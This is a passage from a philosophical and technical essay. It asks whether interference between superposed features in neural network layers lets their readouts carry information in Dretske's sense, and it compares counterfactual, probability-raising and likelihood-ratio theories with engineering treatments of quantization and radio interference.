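Treating the absence of tricks as a channel condition avoids this problem. The probability that there was no trick is then already 1 before the firing, so the second part of the definition fails and the firing doesn't carry that information. This is the right result only if something else supports the assumption that there are no tricks, as the archive's age does. Nothing comparable supports that assumption for a spam filter, and the filter's readouts can't support it either.

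### Loewer's objection and the counterfactual test

Dretske never settled what kind of probability his definition uses. According to *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a blog post by D'Alfonso, Dretske assumed an objective interpretation without arguing for it, and held that a subjective one would leave the formalism almost unchanged. In 1983 the philosopher Barry Loewer objected that none of the standard interpretations serves Dretske's purposes.

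Each of these interpretations of probability causes difficulties. If probabilities are long-run frequencies, a probability of 1 allows exceptions. False alarms could occur at the tenth firing, the hundredth, the thousandth and so on forever, and their share would still shrink towards 0. If probabilities are propensities, meaning physical tendencies to produce a result, they run from cause to effect, but Dretske needs the probability of the cause given the effect. Pressing a button tends to make a bell ring, but the ringing has no tendency to make someone have pressed the button. If probabilities are degrees of belief, information depends on who is assessing the signal, whereas Dretske insists that it is objective.

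Frequencies work better than this suggests for a network with a finite range of inputs, because a share of exactly 1 in a finite set means there are no exceptions, though someone still has to choose the set.

Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed a theory in 2006 that does without probabilities. It holds that a signal carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if the signal would not have occurred had $s$ not been $F$. (They add a clause to exclude cases where $s$ is necessarily $F$.) This condition is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Philosophers usually evaluate a counterfactual by considering the situation most like the actual one among those where the "if" part is true, so false alarms in less similar situations don't matter.

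Cohen and Meskin claimed that their counterfactual theory explains the flow of information better, assumes less about what exists, and makes no reference to anyone's beliefs. Demir (2008), in *Counterfactuals vs. conditional probabilities*, argues that none of these is really an advantage. He later added that the theory lets a signal carry too much information. If a firing carries the information that a letter is in French, it also carries the information that the letter is in French and Napoleon lost at Waterloo, because the nearest situation in which this conjunction is false is one where the letter is in another language. Dretske's definition has the same odd consequence if the outcome at Waterloo was certain beforehand, but the counterfactual theory also has it for uncertain facts that would have been harder to undo than the language of the letter.

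Scarantino, also in 2008, argued that the theory misses real cases of information. A peanut is under one of four shells, and a player has already found the first two empty. When she turns over the third and finds nothing, she learns that the peanut is under the fourth. Dretske's definition counts this as information because it takes account of what she already knows. The theory instead requires that if the peanut had not been under the fourth shell, the third would not have been empty. That is doubtful, because the peanut might have been under the first shell, and the third would still have been empty. Scarantino also objects that the theory doesn't explain what would make such a counterfactual true. The shell game matters little for a layer that has no background knowledge, but the second objection applies to networks too.

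Suppose the French readout fires above 0.6, and being in French adds 1 to it. The auction catalogue gets 0.40 from its wine, 0.35 from its carpets and 0.15 from its clocks, for a total of 0.90, so the readout fires. The firing can't carry the information that the catalogue is in French, because it isn't. On Cohen and Meskin's theory, the firing does carry the information that the catalogue includes wine and that it includes carpets, because the readout would have been only 0.50 without the wine and 0.55 without the carpets, too low to fire. It doesn't carry the information that there are clocks, because the readout would still have been 0.75 without them. On Dretske's definition, the firing doesn't carry the information about wine or carpets either if the range includes a French letter that mentions neither, because that letter would also make the readout fire.

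On a French letter, interference adds only 0.1, giving a readout of 1.1. Had the letter been in English with the same subject matter, the readout would have been 0.1. The firing therefore carries the information that the letter is in French, even though the English catalogue exists and would have caused a false alarm. A French edition of the catalogue has a readout of 1.9, but in English it would still have been 0.90, so its firing doesn't carry the information that the text is in French. Under Dretske's definition, neither firing carries that information as long as the English catalogue is in the range.

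The result for the letter assumes that it would otherwise have been in English. Suppose that being in Spanish adds 0.55 to the French readout. If the letter would otherwise have been in Spanish, its readout would have been 0.65 and would still have fired, so the firing doesn't carry the information that the letter is in French. Spanish may be the nearer alternative because its grammar is closer to French, or English may be nearer because the sender usually writes in English. Running the network on both versions shows which of them makes the readout fire, but the weights don't determine which version to use.

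## When interference is independent of the feature and when it is not

Calling interference noise means treating a fixed number as if it were random, whichever inputs count. Engineers have done this for decades with other kinds of error, such as rounding errors in digital signals and other people's transmissions on a shared radio channel, and they have worked out when it is safe.

### Rounding errors

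A digital telephone line measures a voltage many times a second and rounds each measurement to the nearest of several fixed levels. The rounding error is never more than half the step between levels, and the same voltage always produces the same error. Bennett (1948), in *Spectra of Quantized Signals*, calculated that the mean square error is about one twelfth of the squared step. He also found that these errors affect a call much as an independent source of noise would, because the spectrum of the error at the receiver hardly depends on the spectrum of the signal.

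Suppose the voltage takes all values in a range of exactly $N$ steps equally often. The correlation between the rounding error and the voltage is then $-1/N$. With a single step, every voltage rounds to the same level, so the error falls by as much as the voltage rises and the correlation is −1. With 100 steps, the correlation is only −0.01, even though the voltage still completely determines the error.

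*Statistical Theory of Quantization* (Widrow, Kollár and Liu, 1996) gives a general condition under which quantization error is uncorrelated with the input. If $x$ is the input and $q$ the quantization step, the average of $e^{iux}$ over all inputs has to be zero for every frequency $u$ whose size is above a limit just short of $2\pi/q$. Roughly, the input's probability distribution must have no detail as fine as the step. An engineer can then replace the error with independent random noise, uniform between $-q/2$ and $q/2$, and still get every average of powers and products right. No real signal meets the condition exactly, but a normally distributed one comes very close even if the step is as large as its standard deviation. In that case, successive inputs with a correlation of 99% have errors with a correlation of only 1%.

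The model fails when a signal is simple or not much larger than the step, because the error then depends strongly on the signal and listeners hear gross distortion (Lipshitz 1992). Audio engineers can prevent this by adding a little random noise, called dither, before rounding. Dither with the right statistical properties makes the total error sound like a steady hiss.

### Other people's transmissions

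When several people transmit on the same radio channel, each receiver picks up a sum of their signals, much as a readout picks up a sum of features. According to IEEE's *Multiuser detection*, conventional receivers treat everyone else's signal as background noise. In *Error Exponents of Optimum Decoding for the Interference Channel*, Etkin, Merhav and Ordentlich (2008) point out that the interfering signal is a codeword, and prove that a receiver that takes this into account can make errors strictly less often than one that treats the signal as noise.

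A receiver can use the structure by decoding the strongest interfering message, subtracting its signal, and then decoding the wanted message from what remains. *Interference Networks with Point-to-Point Codes* (2011) gives the conditions under which this works and those under which treating the interference as noise works. Let the background noise have power 1, the wanted signal power $P$ and the interfering signal power $I$. A receiver that treats the interference as noise can handle any rate below $C(P/(1+I))$, where $C(x)$ is proportional to the logarithm of $1+x$. If it decodes and subtracts the interference first, the limit for the wanted message rises to $C(P)$, but the interfering message must also have a rate below $C(I/(1+P))$, because the wanted signal acts as noise while the receiver decodes the interfering message.

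If a wanted signal has a power of 10, an interfering signal has a power of 100, and both senders transmit at the same rate, decoding the interfering signal and subtracting it allows about 24 times the rate that treating it as noise does. If the interfering signal has a power of only 0.1, treating it as noise reduces the rate by less than 4%, and the signal is too faint to decode at any useful rate. *On the Sum-Capacity with Successive Decoding in Interference Channels* (2011) reports that for some channels with weak interference, no method achieves a higher total rate than treating the interference as noise.

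A receiver can also choose which interfering users to decode and treat the rest as noise, as Motahari and Khandani describe in *To Decode the Interference or To Consider it as Noise* (2007). *Optimality of binary power-control in a single cell via majorization* (2011) notes that most systems of the time treated interference as noise, because successive decoding is more complex and an early mistake carries over into later steps.

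An engineer can safely treat a deterministic error as noise when it is nearly uncorrelated with the signal and the receiver can't exploit its structure. A receiver that gets only a rounded voltage usually has no way to work out the error, so whether the noise model holds depends on how correlated the error is with the signal. On the radio channel, people choose their messages independently, so the interference is uncorrelated with the signal, and whether the model holds depends on whether the receiver can make use of the interference.

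### Interference between independent features

For superposition, the correlation half of this test comes down to one formula. Write $I_i$ for the interference in the readout of feature $i$. Since it is a weighted sum of the other features' values,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(I_i, f_i) = \sum_{j\neq i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle \operatorname{Cov}(f_j, f_i).$$

If the features are independent, every covariance on the right is zero, so the sum is zero however large the overlaps are. In the pentagon with independent features, for example, the interference is uncorrelated with feature 1, even though it often causes false alarms.

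Whether interference counts as noise also depends on what reads the activation vector. A single projection cannot remove interference. Vompa's stepwise autoencoders subtract what they have already reconstructed before they read the remainder, much like a radio receiver that decodes a signal and subtracts it. The same interference can therefore be noise for a one-step readout and usable structure for a decoder that works in several steps.

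The noise model therefore fits when features are sparse and weakly correlated and the readout takes one step. Prieto and colleagues add that each feature direction must in this case have a length of about 1, so that the bias and the ReLU filter out the interference but not the feature's own contribution.

The model predicts only how often interference will cause a false alarm, but Dretske's condition depends on whether interference can ever cause one. Bennett used a guarantee of this stricter kind to explain why telephone engineers round signals. A receiver can restore the rounded levels exactly if the disturbance on the line is less than half a step. The condition $k\mu<\tfrac12$ for wide layers follows the same reasoning, and neither guarantee needs a noise model.

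### Features that occur together

If features are correlated, the covariance need not be zero. If a feature's direction leans towards those of features that usually occur with it and away from those of features that rarely do, its interference tends to be higher when the feature is present, which helps the readout.

Suppose the inputs are dates, and a two-dimensional layer encodes whether a date is a Saturday, whether it is a Sunday, and whether it falls on a weekend. Each feature direction has a squared length of 2/3. The Saturday and Sunday directions are 120° apart, and the weekend direction is halfway between them. The overlap between Saturday and Sunday is then −1/3, and the overlap between weekend and either day is +1/3.

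On a Saturday, the Saturday readout gets 2/3 from its own feature and 1/3 from the weekend feature, for a total of 1. The Sunday readout gets −1/3 from Saturday and +1/3 from the weekend, for a total of 0. The weekend readout is 1. The same holds on Sundays with the two days swapped, and on weekdays all three readouts are 0. So two dimensions encode three features with no error and no ReLU. Elhage and colleagues' result that a linear network never gains from superposition is about independent features, so it doesn't apply here.

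Prieto and colleagues derive the general rule. Take an autoencoder without a ReLU, and measure the feature values from their averages. It reconstructs the list of feature values $f$ as $\hat f = Pf$, where the entry $P_{ij}$ is the overlap $\langle w_i, w_j\rangle$. The best choice of $P$ for a layer of $m$ dimensions projects $f$ onto the $m$ directions in which the feature values vary most. If the covariance matrix of the features has a rank of at most $m$, the values never vary in any other direction, so the projection leaves them unchanged and $\hat f_i = f_i$. The feature's own contribution is $P_{ii} f_i$, and the interference must supply the rest:

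$$I_i = (1 - P_{ii})\, f_i.$$

The interference is then proportional to the feature. For the dates, $P_{ii}$ is 2/3 and interference supplies the remaining third. The feature's value determines the readout, so there is no noise even when the source is that single feature.

Real text doesn't have a covariance matrix of such low rank. A few patterns of words that occur together account for much of the variation, but never all of it. Part of the interference is therefore proportional to the feature, and the rest is unhelpful, though a ReLU with a negative bias can still reduce it.

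### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

To see how much of this happens with real correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and marks each word with a 1 if it occurs there and a 0 if it doesn't. This format is called a bag of words because it ignores word order. The features are known exactly, but their correlations come from real writing. The researchers used about 1.6 million samples for training and 180,000 for validation. The autoencoders were the type Elhage and colleagues used, with a bias and a ReLU at the end.

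When a sample contains "Christmas" and no other word from the vocabulary, the autoencoder's output for the feature "Christmas is present" is only 0.2, although the correct value is 1. In real samples, words such as "December" and "day" raise the output. Interference brought it closer to 1 in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas", so interference is not only harmful.

When "Christmas" is absent, "December" alone raises the "Christmas" output only slightly, because the negative bias and the ReLU remove most of what it adds. The same bias also lowers the output when "Christmas" appears in unusual contexts. A list of all the months has little effect either, because the months' feature directions form a rough circle in calendar order, so their contributions to the "Christmas" readout nearly cancel.

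The outputs for rarer words depend even more on the surrounding words. The output for "Beatles" is close to zero when the word occurs alone, yet the autoencoder explains more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames on validation data. In every validation sample that contained "mbar", a unit of air pressure, words such as "barometric" improved the output for "mbar".

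How much a network relies on helpful interference depends on how few dimensions it has and on whether training penalises large weights. If each of 10,000 feature directions has a length of about 1, as the noise-filtering arrangement requires, the squared weights add up to about 10,000. For a projection onto $m$ dimensions, they add up to only $m$. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, therefore favours the projection, and so does a layer with far fewer dimensions than features. The feature directions formed clear clusters of related words, such as sports terms or proper names, when the layer had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

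The change is sharper in a smaller experiment with 12 artificial features that were correlated in a circle, like the months. With fewer than six dimensions, an autoencoder with a ReLU arranged the feature directions in the same circle as an autoencoder without one. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs instead, and the ReLU removed the interference. With 12, each feature had its own dimension.

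One network can use both arrangements. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could explain at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear one. More than half of the vocabulary was in neither group. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles in a small two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words it had seen so far, which is close to the autoencoder's task. They don't fully explain when a network will use one arrangement rather than the other. Correlation between features doesn't determine the arrangement by itself. Shi and colleagues note that, depending on the training objective, features that often occur together may instead need well-separated directions.

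### What a firing for "Christmas" indicates

A firing can be more trustworthy when the interfering feature tends to occur with the feature being read, even if the weights and the overlap between the features stay the same. Suppose "Christmas" and "December" each occur in 1% of texts, and either word is enough to make the "Christmas" readout fire. If the words occur independently, a text that makes the readout fire has about a 50% chance of containing "Christmas". If half of the texts with "December" also contain "Christmas", the chance is 67%, and if all of them do, it is 100%.

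This makes it less clear what the firing indicates. Suppose "Christmas" adds 0.4 to the readout, "December", "carols" and "Santa" add 0.25 each, and the threshold is 0.6. The readout then fires if the text contains "Christmas" and any one of the other words, or all three of the others without "Christmas". A firing therefore guarantees that the text contains at least two of the four words, whatever the input distribution, but it guarantees "Christmas" only if no text in the range contains the other three without it.

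Suppose every firing on the training data is on a text with "Christmas". For Dretske, it matters whether this is a coincidence. He imagines that all the spheres in some domain happen to be plastic. If that is an accident, a brain state can depend on an object's being spherical without depending on its being plastic, and it carries only the information that the object is spherical. Similarly, if one person happens to call one telephone whenever someone else calls another, the second telephone's ring carries no information about the first caller. Dretske says that such a coincidence doesn't affect the conditional probability. His probabilities therefore can't be simple counts over the training data, which would show a perfect correlation.

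The link between "December" and "Christmas" is not an accident of this kind, because people celebrate Christmas in December and write about the two together. Both words therefore depend on what the text is about. Dretske allows for indirect dependence, as when a barometer depends on the state of the atmosphere and, through that, on the coming weather. But someone can easily write about December, carols and Santa without using the word "Christmas". On Dretske's account, the firing carries the information that the word is present only if the link has an explanation and no exceptions, so here it does not carry that information.

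The philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks this asks too much. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* reports her objection that if signals carried information only when a natural law made the probability 1, animals could not use that information. An animal that finds food by relying on a local regularity has little need for a law. A network's training likewise exploits any regularity in its data that reduces the error.

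In the linear case, the best projection depends only on the covariance matrix of the training data. Suppose that all the French texts in a training set came from one newspaper that prints air pressure in millibars, and no other text mentioned the unit. The autoencoder would arrange the feature directions for French and "mbar" just as it would if a law connected them. Nobody could tell from the weights whether the correlation was lawful, because that depends on how the texts were produced.

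Deleting a word and running the network again can still show what a particular firing depends on. In the example with four words, a text that contains only "Christmas" and "December" has a readout of 0.65. Deleting "Christmas" lowers it to 0.25, which is too low to fire, so the firing depended on that word. In a text with all four words, deleting "Christmas" lowers the readout from 1.15 to 0.75, which is still high enough to fire. That firing therefore doesn't depend on "Christmas" in the way that the reading of Dretske's thermometer depends on his room.

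The Wikipedia experiments support different answers for different words. The output for "Beatles" requires both the word and the words that usually appear with it, since "Beatles" alone produces almost nothing and the bias suppresses most of what the other words produce alone. To the extent that this suppression works, a firing indicates something narrower than the cluster, namely "Beatles" together with its usual words. When "Beatles" appears without them, the output misses it, which Dretske's condition permits.

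When the autoencoder reconstructs a word badly, activation along that word's feature direction is better read as a sign of a cluster of related words than of the word itself. Prieto and colleagues looked separately at words for which the autoencoder explained less than 30% of the variance, and found that their feature directions still clustered by meaning. An autoencoder can place the direction for a rare medical term near those for other medical terms while encoding little about whether that term is present. The direction's position then shows which words the term tends to occur with, but activation along it may indicate little more than that the text is about medicine.

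### Texts that lack the training correlations

Interference from correlated features is less helpful on texts whose correlations differ from those in the training sample. Prieto and colleagues note that the weights reflect the training correlations, so the interference matches the feature less closely on such texts.

The earlier readout, which fires for either "Christmas" or "December", was right about "Christmas" 67% of the time when half of the texts with "December" also contained "Christmas". In a collection of dated business letters where 10% mention "December" and 1% mention "Christmas", independently of each other, the probability of "Christmas" given a firing falls to about 9%. Part of the drop is due to "December" being more common. If each word appeared in 1% of the letters, losing the correlation alone would have lowered the figure to 50%.

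The activation vector itself can lose information, not only the firings. Suppose "barometric" and "mbar" always occurred together in training. A linear autoencoder can then represent both words by the same vector, whose squared length is ½. When both words are present, each readout gets ½ from its own word and ½ from the other, for a total of 1. If a new text contains only one of them, both readouts are ½. The activation vector is the same whichever word it is, so no decoder can tell which is present. This equivocation did not show up in training because neither word occurred without the other.

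Without the correlations, the interference becomes more like the noise of the standard picture, but the network is poorly suited to filtering it out. A network that filters noise keeps each feature's own contribution to its readout near 1. In a linear autoencoder with 200 dimensions for 10,000 words, a word's own contribution, $P_{ii}$, averages only 0.02, because these values add up to the number of dimensions. Frequent words usually get more than the average and rare ones less. When the words that usually appear with a word are absent, very little of its readout is left to detect.

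The readouts for Saturday, Sunday and the weekend don't have this weakness. A Saturday is a weekend day by definition, so no new collection of dates can separate the two features. The link between Christmas and December has a good explanation too, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Many Orthodox churches celebrate Christmas on 7 January, and texts about them may mention "January" alongside "Christmas" more often than "December". In those texts, a "Christmas" readout trained on other texts would get less help from "December". A readout that depends on accompanying words as heavily as the one for "Beatles" does might not fire at all.

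## Theories of information that accept less than certainty

Few of the readouts examined so far meet Dretske's condition, and even some that almost never give false alarms fail it. Either interference deprives most readouts of this information, or Dretske's condition is too strict. Many philosophers think it is too strict, for reasons unrelated to neural networks.

Suppes said so in 1983, in a commentary on Dretske's précis. Besides the Geiger counter, he gives several examples from daily life. In one, he phones his lawyer, who is on vacation. The office doesn't know exactly where the lawyer is, but knows that he was due to fly to New York yesterday and to be in Washington tomorrow, so he is almost certainly on the East Coast. Most people would call this information about the lawyer's whereabouts, even though it leaves some doubt.

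Suppes also complains that Dretske neglects measurement. Dretske had written that an attendant who consults a boiler's gauge knows the pressure. Suppes replies that the attendant knows at most what the gauge reads, and that physicists have long reported their observations with a standard error. This practice suits features with graded values. If interference has a standard deviation of 0.125, a researcher can report a readout of 0.8 as 0.8 ± 0.125 without asking whether it makes anything certain. However, Suppes has in mind errors whose causes nobody can identify, whereas interference comes from other features, and a decoder that works out their values can subtract it.

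### Raising a probability

Scarantino gives up the threshold altogether. On his theory, a signal $r$ carries information about whether $s$ is $F$, relative to background data $d$, if and only if

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, d) \neq P(s \text{ is } F \mid d).$$

A vervet monkey's alarm call carries information about an eagle because it raises the probability that an eagle is present, though not to 1. A frown carries information about anger in the same way.

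He argues that Dretske's definition blends two notions that Rudolf Carnap separated in 1950. The incremental support a signal gives to a state is the change it makes to the state's probability. The overall support is the probability the state ends up with. Dretske requires positive incremental support and an overall support of 1. Scarantino measures incremental support in bits (leaving $d$ implicit) by

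$$\log_2 \frac{P(s \mid r)}{P(s)},$$

which is positive if the signal makes the state more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. Averaged over all combinations of state and signal, this gives the engineers' mutual information.

The pentagon with its threshold at 0 is a good test, because two thirds of the firings are false alarms when each feature is on 1% of the time. A firing raises the probability that feature 1 is on from 0.01 to 0.341, a factor of 34.1, or 5.09 bits. On Scarantino's theory, then, this unreliable readout carries plenty of information about its feature.

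The readout also carries information about the features that disturb it. With $q = 1-p$ as before, a given neighbour is on while the readout fires with probability

$$p^2(1-p^2) + p\,q^3,$$

where the first term covers inputs with feature 1 on and the second those with it off. At $p = 0.01$ this is 0.0098, and the readout fires with probability 0.0293, so a firing raises the neighbour's probability from 0.01 to 0.334. That is 5.06 bits, almost exactly what the firing provides about feature 1. The table gives the probability of each feature after a firing, with the change in bits, for the three thresholds considered earlier.

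| Threshold | Feature 1 | Each neighbour | Each far feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 (5.09) | 0.33 (5.06) | 0.003 (−1.57) |
| 0.4 | 0.99 (6.63) | 0.02 (0.99) | 0.0002 (−5.65) |
| 0.7 | 1 (6.64) | 0.01 (0.0003) | 0.000001 (−13.3) |

Scarantino's condition gives the low-threshold readout too much content, whereas Dretske's gave it too little. Even at a threshold of 0.7, where a firing makes feature 1 certain, the firing is also strong evidence that the far features are absent, because either of them would nearly always have pulled the readout below the threshold. In a wide layer, where almost every pair of directions overlaps, a firing will shift the probabilities of thousands of features, most of them very slightly.

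The surplus contents don't contradict each other. Scarantino distinguishes carrying information *about* a state from carrying the information *that* it obtains, and the second phrase suggests conclusive support. A firing at threshold 0 raises the probability that only feature 1 is on from about 1% to about 33%, and it raises the probability that only feature 2 is on by the same amount. Both can become more probable even though they can't both be true. The sizes of these increases also rank the contents. Feature 1 comes out far ahead at a threshold of 0.4 or above, but the ranking is nearly a tie at a threshold of 0.

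A full description of a readout needs both overall and incremental support. When the readout fires at threshold 0, feature 1 gets more overall support if features are on half the time (0.80, against 0.34 when they are rare), but more incremental support if they are rare (5.09 bits, against 0.68 when they are on half the time).

### Accidents and absent features

Scarantino also counts accidental correlations, which adds still more to a signal's content. Suppose all the coins in someone's pocket happen to be silver. For a person whose background data include this, the news that a coin is in that pocket carries the information that it is silver. Similarly, relative to the training set whose French texts all came from one newspaper, a French readout carries information about the word "mbar", which only that newspaper printed. Scarantino treats whether a signal carries information and whether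 it does so reliably as separate questions, and an accidental correlation gives no reason to expect that it will hold in new texts.

Scarantino's theory can apply to a layer of a network, which has no background knowledge, because he allows the background data to be hypothetical. He also welcomes Ruth Millikan's suggestion that the relevant frequencies are those in the samples an animal has itself encountered. Her example was bacteria that follow the Earth's magnetic field towards water with little oxygen. A northward pull is a good sign of such water in the northern hemisphere and a bad one in the southern, so the correlation depends on which bacteria one counts. For a network, the training data are the obvious counterpart of an animal's samples. Scarantino accepts that information is then no longer independent of every possible user, although it remains objective once someone has fixed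 the background data.

Millikan and Scarantino disagree about whether a signal can carry information about something that isn't there. Suppose that only feature 2 is on, but the readout of feature 1 fires. As Scarantino presents Millikan's view, this firing is a sign of feature 2 and not of feature 1, because something can be a sign only of what is actually the case. Scarantino holds that it carries information about both features. He imagines a rat that has learned that a bell precedes an electric shock, though once in a thousand trials sugar pellets follow instead. On Millikan's theory, the bell in that rare trial is a sign of sugar, yet the rat freezes. A later layer that receives only the firing is in the same position, because it responds the same way whichever feature caused the firing. Explaining what the layer does therefore requires the probabilities for firings of that type.

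### A list of ratios as the content

In 2010 Brian Skyrms proposed that the content of a signal is the full list of its log ratios, one for each state of the world. Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, defends the same view and traces its mathematics to Alan Turing's codebreaking at Bletchley Park. Going round the pentagon from feature 1, the list for a firing at threshold 0 is

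$$\langle 5.09,\ 5.06,\ -1.57,\ -1.57,\ 5.06\rangle.$$

This changes the complaint about surplus content, because the firing now has one content, which includes its effect on the neighbours. The theory still distinguishes this readout from that of feature 2, which has a different list whose second entry is the largest. But a researcher who labels a direction "French" keeps one entry and drops the others. That is reasonable if the entry is much larger than the rest, but hard to defend if another is within 0.03 bits of it.

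Scarantino finds two faults with Skyrms's version. First, the numbers don't specify which states they concern, so signals about entirely different things could have the same content. Adding labels easily fixes this. Second, the list omits the resulting probabilities. A ratio of 34 raises a feature's probability from 1% to 34%, but it raises the probability of a feature that is on for one input in 100,000 only to about one in 3,000. Scarantino therefore includes both the ratio and the resulting probability in the content.

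Isaac offers some practical support for the ratios. John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy built a list of numbers for each word from how often other words appear near it, and tested several kinds of list on tasks such as finding synonyms. Log ratios did best when Bullinaria and Levy replaced the negative values with zeros, and worst when they kept them. Isaac blames limited data, since two words may fail to occur together in a sample for many uninteresting reasons. The negative entries in the pentagon come from exact probabilities, so limited data is not a reason to delete them.

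A list of ratios also gives odd results about error. If a firing raises the probability of French and the text turns out to be English, the list isn't wrong, because the probability did go up. Isaac conjectures that error might arise when the probabilities themselves change, but says that nobody has yet worked out a theory of information for a world where they do. The earlier readout for "Christmas" gives an example. In the first collection of texts, a firing raised the probability of the word from 1% to 67%, or 6.1 bits. In the dated business letters, a firing raised it from 1% to only 9%, or 3.2 bits. If the first collection fixed the content, then the content of every firing on the letters is wrong about the change in probability, even when the letter does contain "Christmas".

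### Choosing the strongest link

Some theorists want to assign each signal a single content without using a threshold. Sebastián and Artiga explain in *Information and Metacognition* that any threshold below 1 looks arbitrary, so newer theories compare states and select the one with the strongest statistical link to the signal.

These theories differ in how they measure the link between a signal and what it represents. *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (Aizawa, 1994) examines Dan Lloyd's proposal that a signal represents the event that is most probable given the signal, provided that some further conditions hold. Marius Usher and Chris Eliasmith instead compare the ratio of each state's probability given the signal to its unconditional probability. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, show that the state with the highest ratio is always the state that makes the signal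 most probable.

In the pentagon with threshold 0, both measures select feature 1 among single features. The probability of feature 1 given a firing is 0.341, compared with 0.334 for each neighbour, and the probability of a firing is 0.9999 given feature 1 and 0.980 given a neighbour. By these measures, the readout represents feature 1 even though feature 1 is absent in about two thirds of firings. This result is welcome because a theory of representation should allow for error, but it depends on very small margins.

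Suppose that the weights stay the same but one neighbour becomes five times as common, at 5%, while the other features stay at 1%. When feature 1's readout fires, that neighbour now has a probability of 0.72 and feature 1 only 0.15, so by Lloyd's measure the readout represents the neighbour. The ratios still favour feature 1, by 14.8 to 14.5, but Usher also requires that no other representation be a better sign of the same state. Feature 1's readout fails this second condition, because the firing of the other neighbour's readout raises the probability of feature 1 to 0.33. On Usher's theory, feature 1's readout therefore represents neither feature 1 nor its common neighbour.

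The candidates can also be disjunctions of features. Given a firing, feature 1 or one of its neighbours is certainly on, so on a theory that selects the most probable candidate, the firing indicates this disjunction rather than feature 1. Roche and Sober show that such theories always select the disjunction over its parts when the parts exclude each other and each sometimes accompanies the signal. Lloyd tries to exclude disjunctions by admitting only "natural" events. That may rule out "in French or in Spanish", but "in a Romance language" seems natural enough and covers both.

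Ratios avoid this, since feature 1's ratio is 34.1 and the disjunction's is 33.7. But the ratio is slightly higher still for the combination of feature 2 being on and both far features being off, because the readout of feature 1 always fires in that case, while it fails to fire once in 10,000 cases when feature 1 is on. Ratios therefore give the intended answer only if someone first restricts the candidates to single features.

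Earlier layers cause a further problem. Suppose that French text makes a readout in an early layer fire, which makes a readout in a later layer fire. The later readout will usually have a closer statistical link to the early readout than to the language of the text, so a ratio theory implies that the later readout represents the early one. Sebastián and Artiga raise the same difficulty for brains, where a state that responds to moving red objects also depends on an earlier state that responds to motion. Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories and 240 combinations of them. Some could avoid choosing the disjunction and others could avoid choosing the nearer cause, but none could do both. A further theory they found, based on squared probabilities, can do both, but they consider its measure strange and show that it fails a stricter version of the test. One can exclude earlier layers by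 considering only properties of the input, as this discussion has done, but that restriction doesn't come from the probabilities.

### Conjunctions and chains

Dretske required a probability of 1 partly because of what happens to conjunctions and chains of signals at lower probabilities. Suppes accepts these results but does not consider them an objection to accepting less than certainty, because people should be more cautious about a conclusion the more pieces of evidence it depends on.

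When a signal makes several contents probable but not certain, the probability that all of them are true usually falls as more are combined. If each of ten independent contents has a probability of 0.98, all ten are true about 82% of the time. Without independence, the figure can be anywhere from 80% to 98%. For all ten to be true 98% of the time, each independent content would need a probability of 0.998. In the wide random layer with eight features on, 98% of firings were correct, and if false alarms were independent, about 12% of inputs would have at least one. To work out how probable a combination is, one must also know how the errors are related. This is unnecessary under Dretske's theory, which requires each content to have a probability of 1.

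For chains, Suppes speaks of a "decay of information", such as happens when people pass on a story. A formula in Roche and Sober gives the rate. Suppose that $C$ is evidence for $B$ and $B$ is evidence for $A$, and that once it is settled whether $B$ holds, $C$ makes no further difference to $A$. Then

$$P(A\mid C)-P(A)=\frac{[P(A\mid B)-P(A)]\,[P(B\mid C)-P(B)]}{1-P(B)}.$$

Suppose each state in a chain has a prior probability of 0.01, and each link raises the probability of the next state to 0.98. The probability of the original state is then about 0.82 after ten links and about 0.14 after 100. A probability of 0.14 is too low to justify believing that the state occurred, but it is still 14 times the prior. In bits, the support falls from 6.6 after one link to 6.4 after ten and 3.8 after 100.

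But if $C$ also affects $A$ by some other route, the support can change direction, which is worse than decay. Take the pentagon with its features numbered in order, $p = 0.01$ and a threshold of 0. When readout 1 fires, the probability that readout 2 fires rises from 0.03 to 0.67. When readout 2 fires, the probability of feature 3 rises from 0.01 to 0.33. Yet when readout 1 fires, the probability of feature 3 falls from 0.01 to 0.003, because feature 3 pushes readout 2 up and readout 1 down. Two steps that each raise a probability can thus combine into one that lowers it. Suppes's comparison with copying errors doesn't cover this reversal. Dretske's condition rules it out, so giving up that condition is a real loss.

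Later layers can, however, combine readouts instead of relying on a chain of single firings. Suppose a later unit responds only when readouts 5, 1 and 2 all fire. Feature 1 alone triggers all three. Feature 2 alone triggers readouts 1 and 2 but not 5, and feature 5 alone triggers readouts 5 and 1 but not 2. The probability that feature 1 is on is about 0.99 given that the unit responds, compared with at most 0.34 given that any one of the readouts fires. The unit misses feature 1 about 4% of the time.

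Lloyd's imaginary creature Squint, which Aizawa describes, works in a similar way. It has two unreliable light detectors and moves forward only when both fire. Because the detectors misfire independently, they seldom misfire together. Interference may not be independent across readouts, and if the same English texts disturb several readouts at once, combining them will help less. Still, a later layer can get good results from readouts that are far from certain, so it doesn't need Dretske's guarantees. Experiments would have to show how often the layers of a language model combine readouts in this way.

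### What the bag of balls proves

Dretske could best reply by appealing to knowledge. In his example, a woman who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even if it is. Information is valuable because people can learn from it, so a theory that accepts information too weak to give knowledge seems to be about something other than information.

This reply is harder to dismiss than the appeal to channel conditions, and Scarantino largely concedes it. His theory doesn't reduce knowledge to information, and he doesn't think any theory could do that and also explain how animals use alarm calls and tracks in the snow.

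The bag is a poor example against him. If the woman already knew what was in it, the probability of red was 0.94 both before and after the draw, so the draw gave her no information about the colour on his theory either. If she had thought red and white equally likely and then learned what was in the bag, learning this raised the probability of red from 0.5 to 0.94, a gain of 0.91 bits. It seems right that she has then learned something about the ball's colour without knowing what colour it is.

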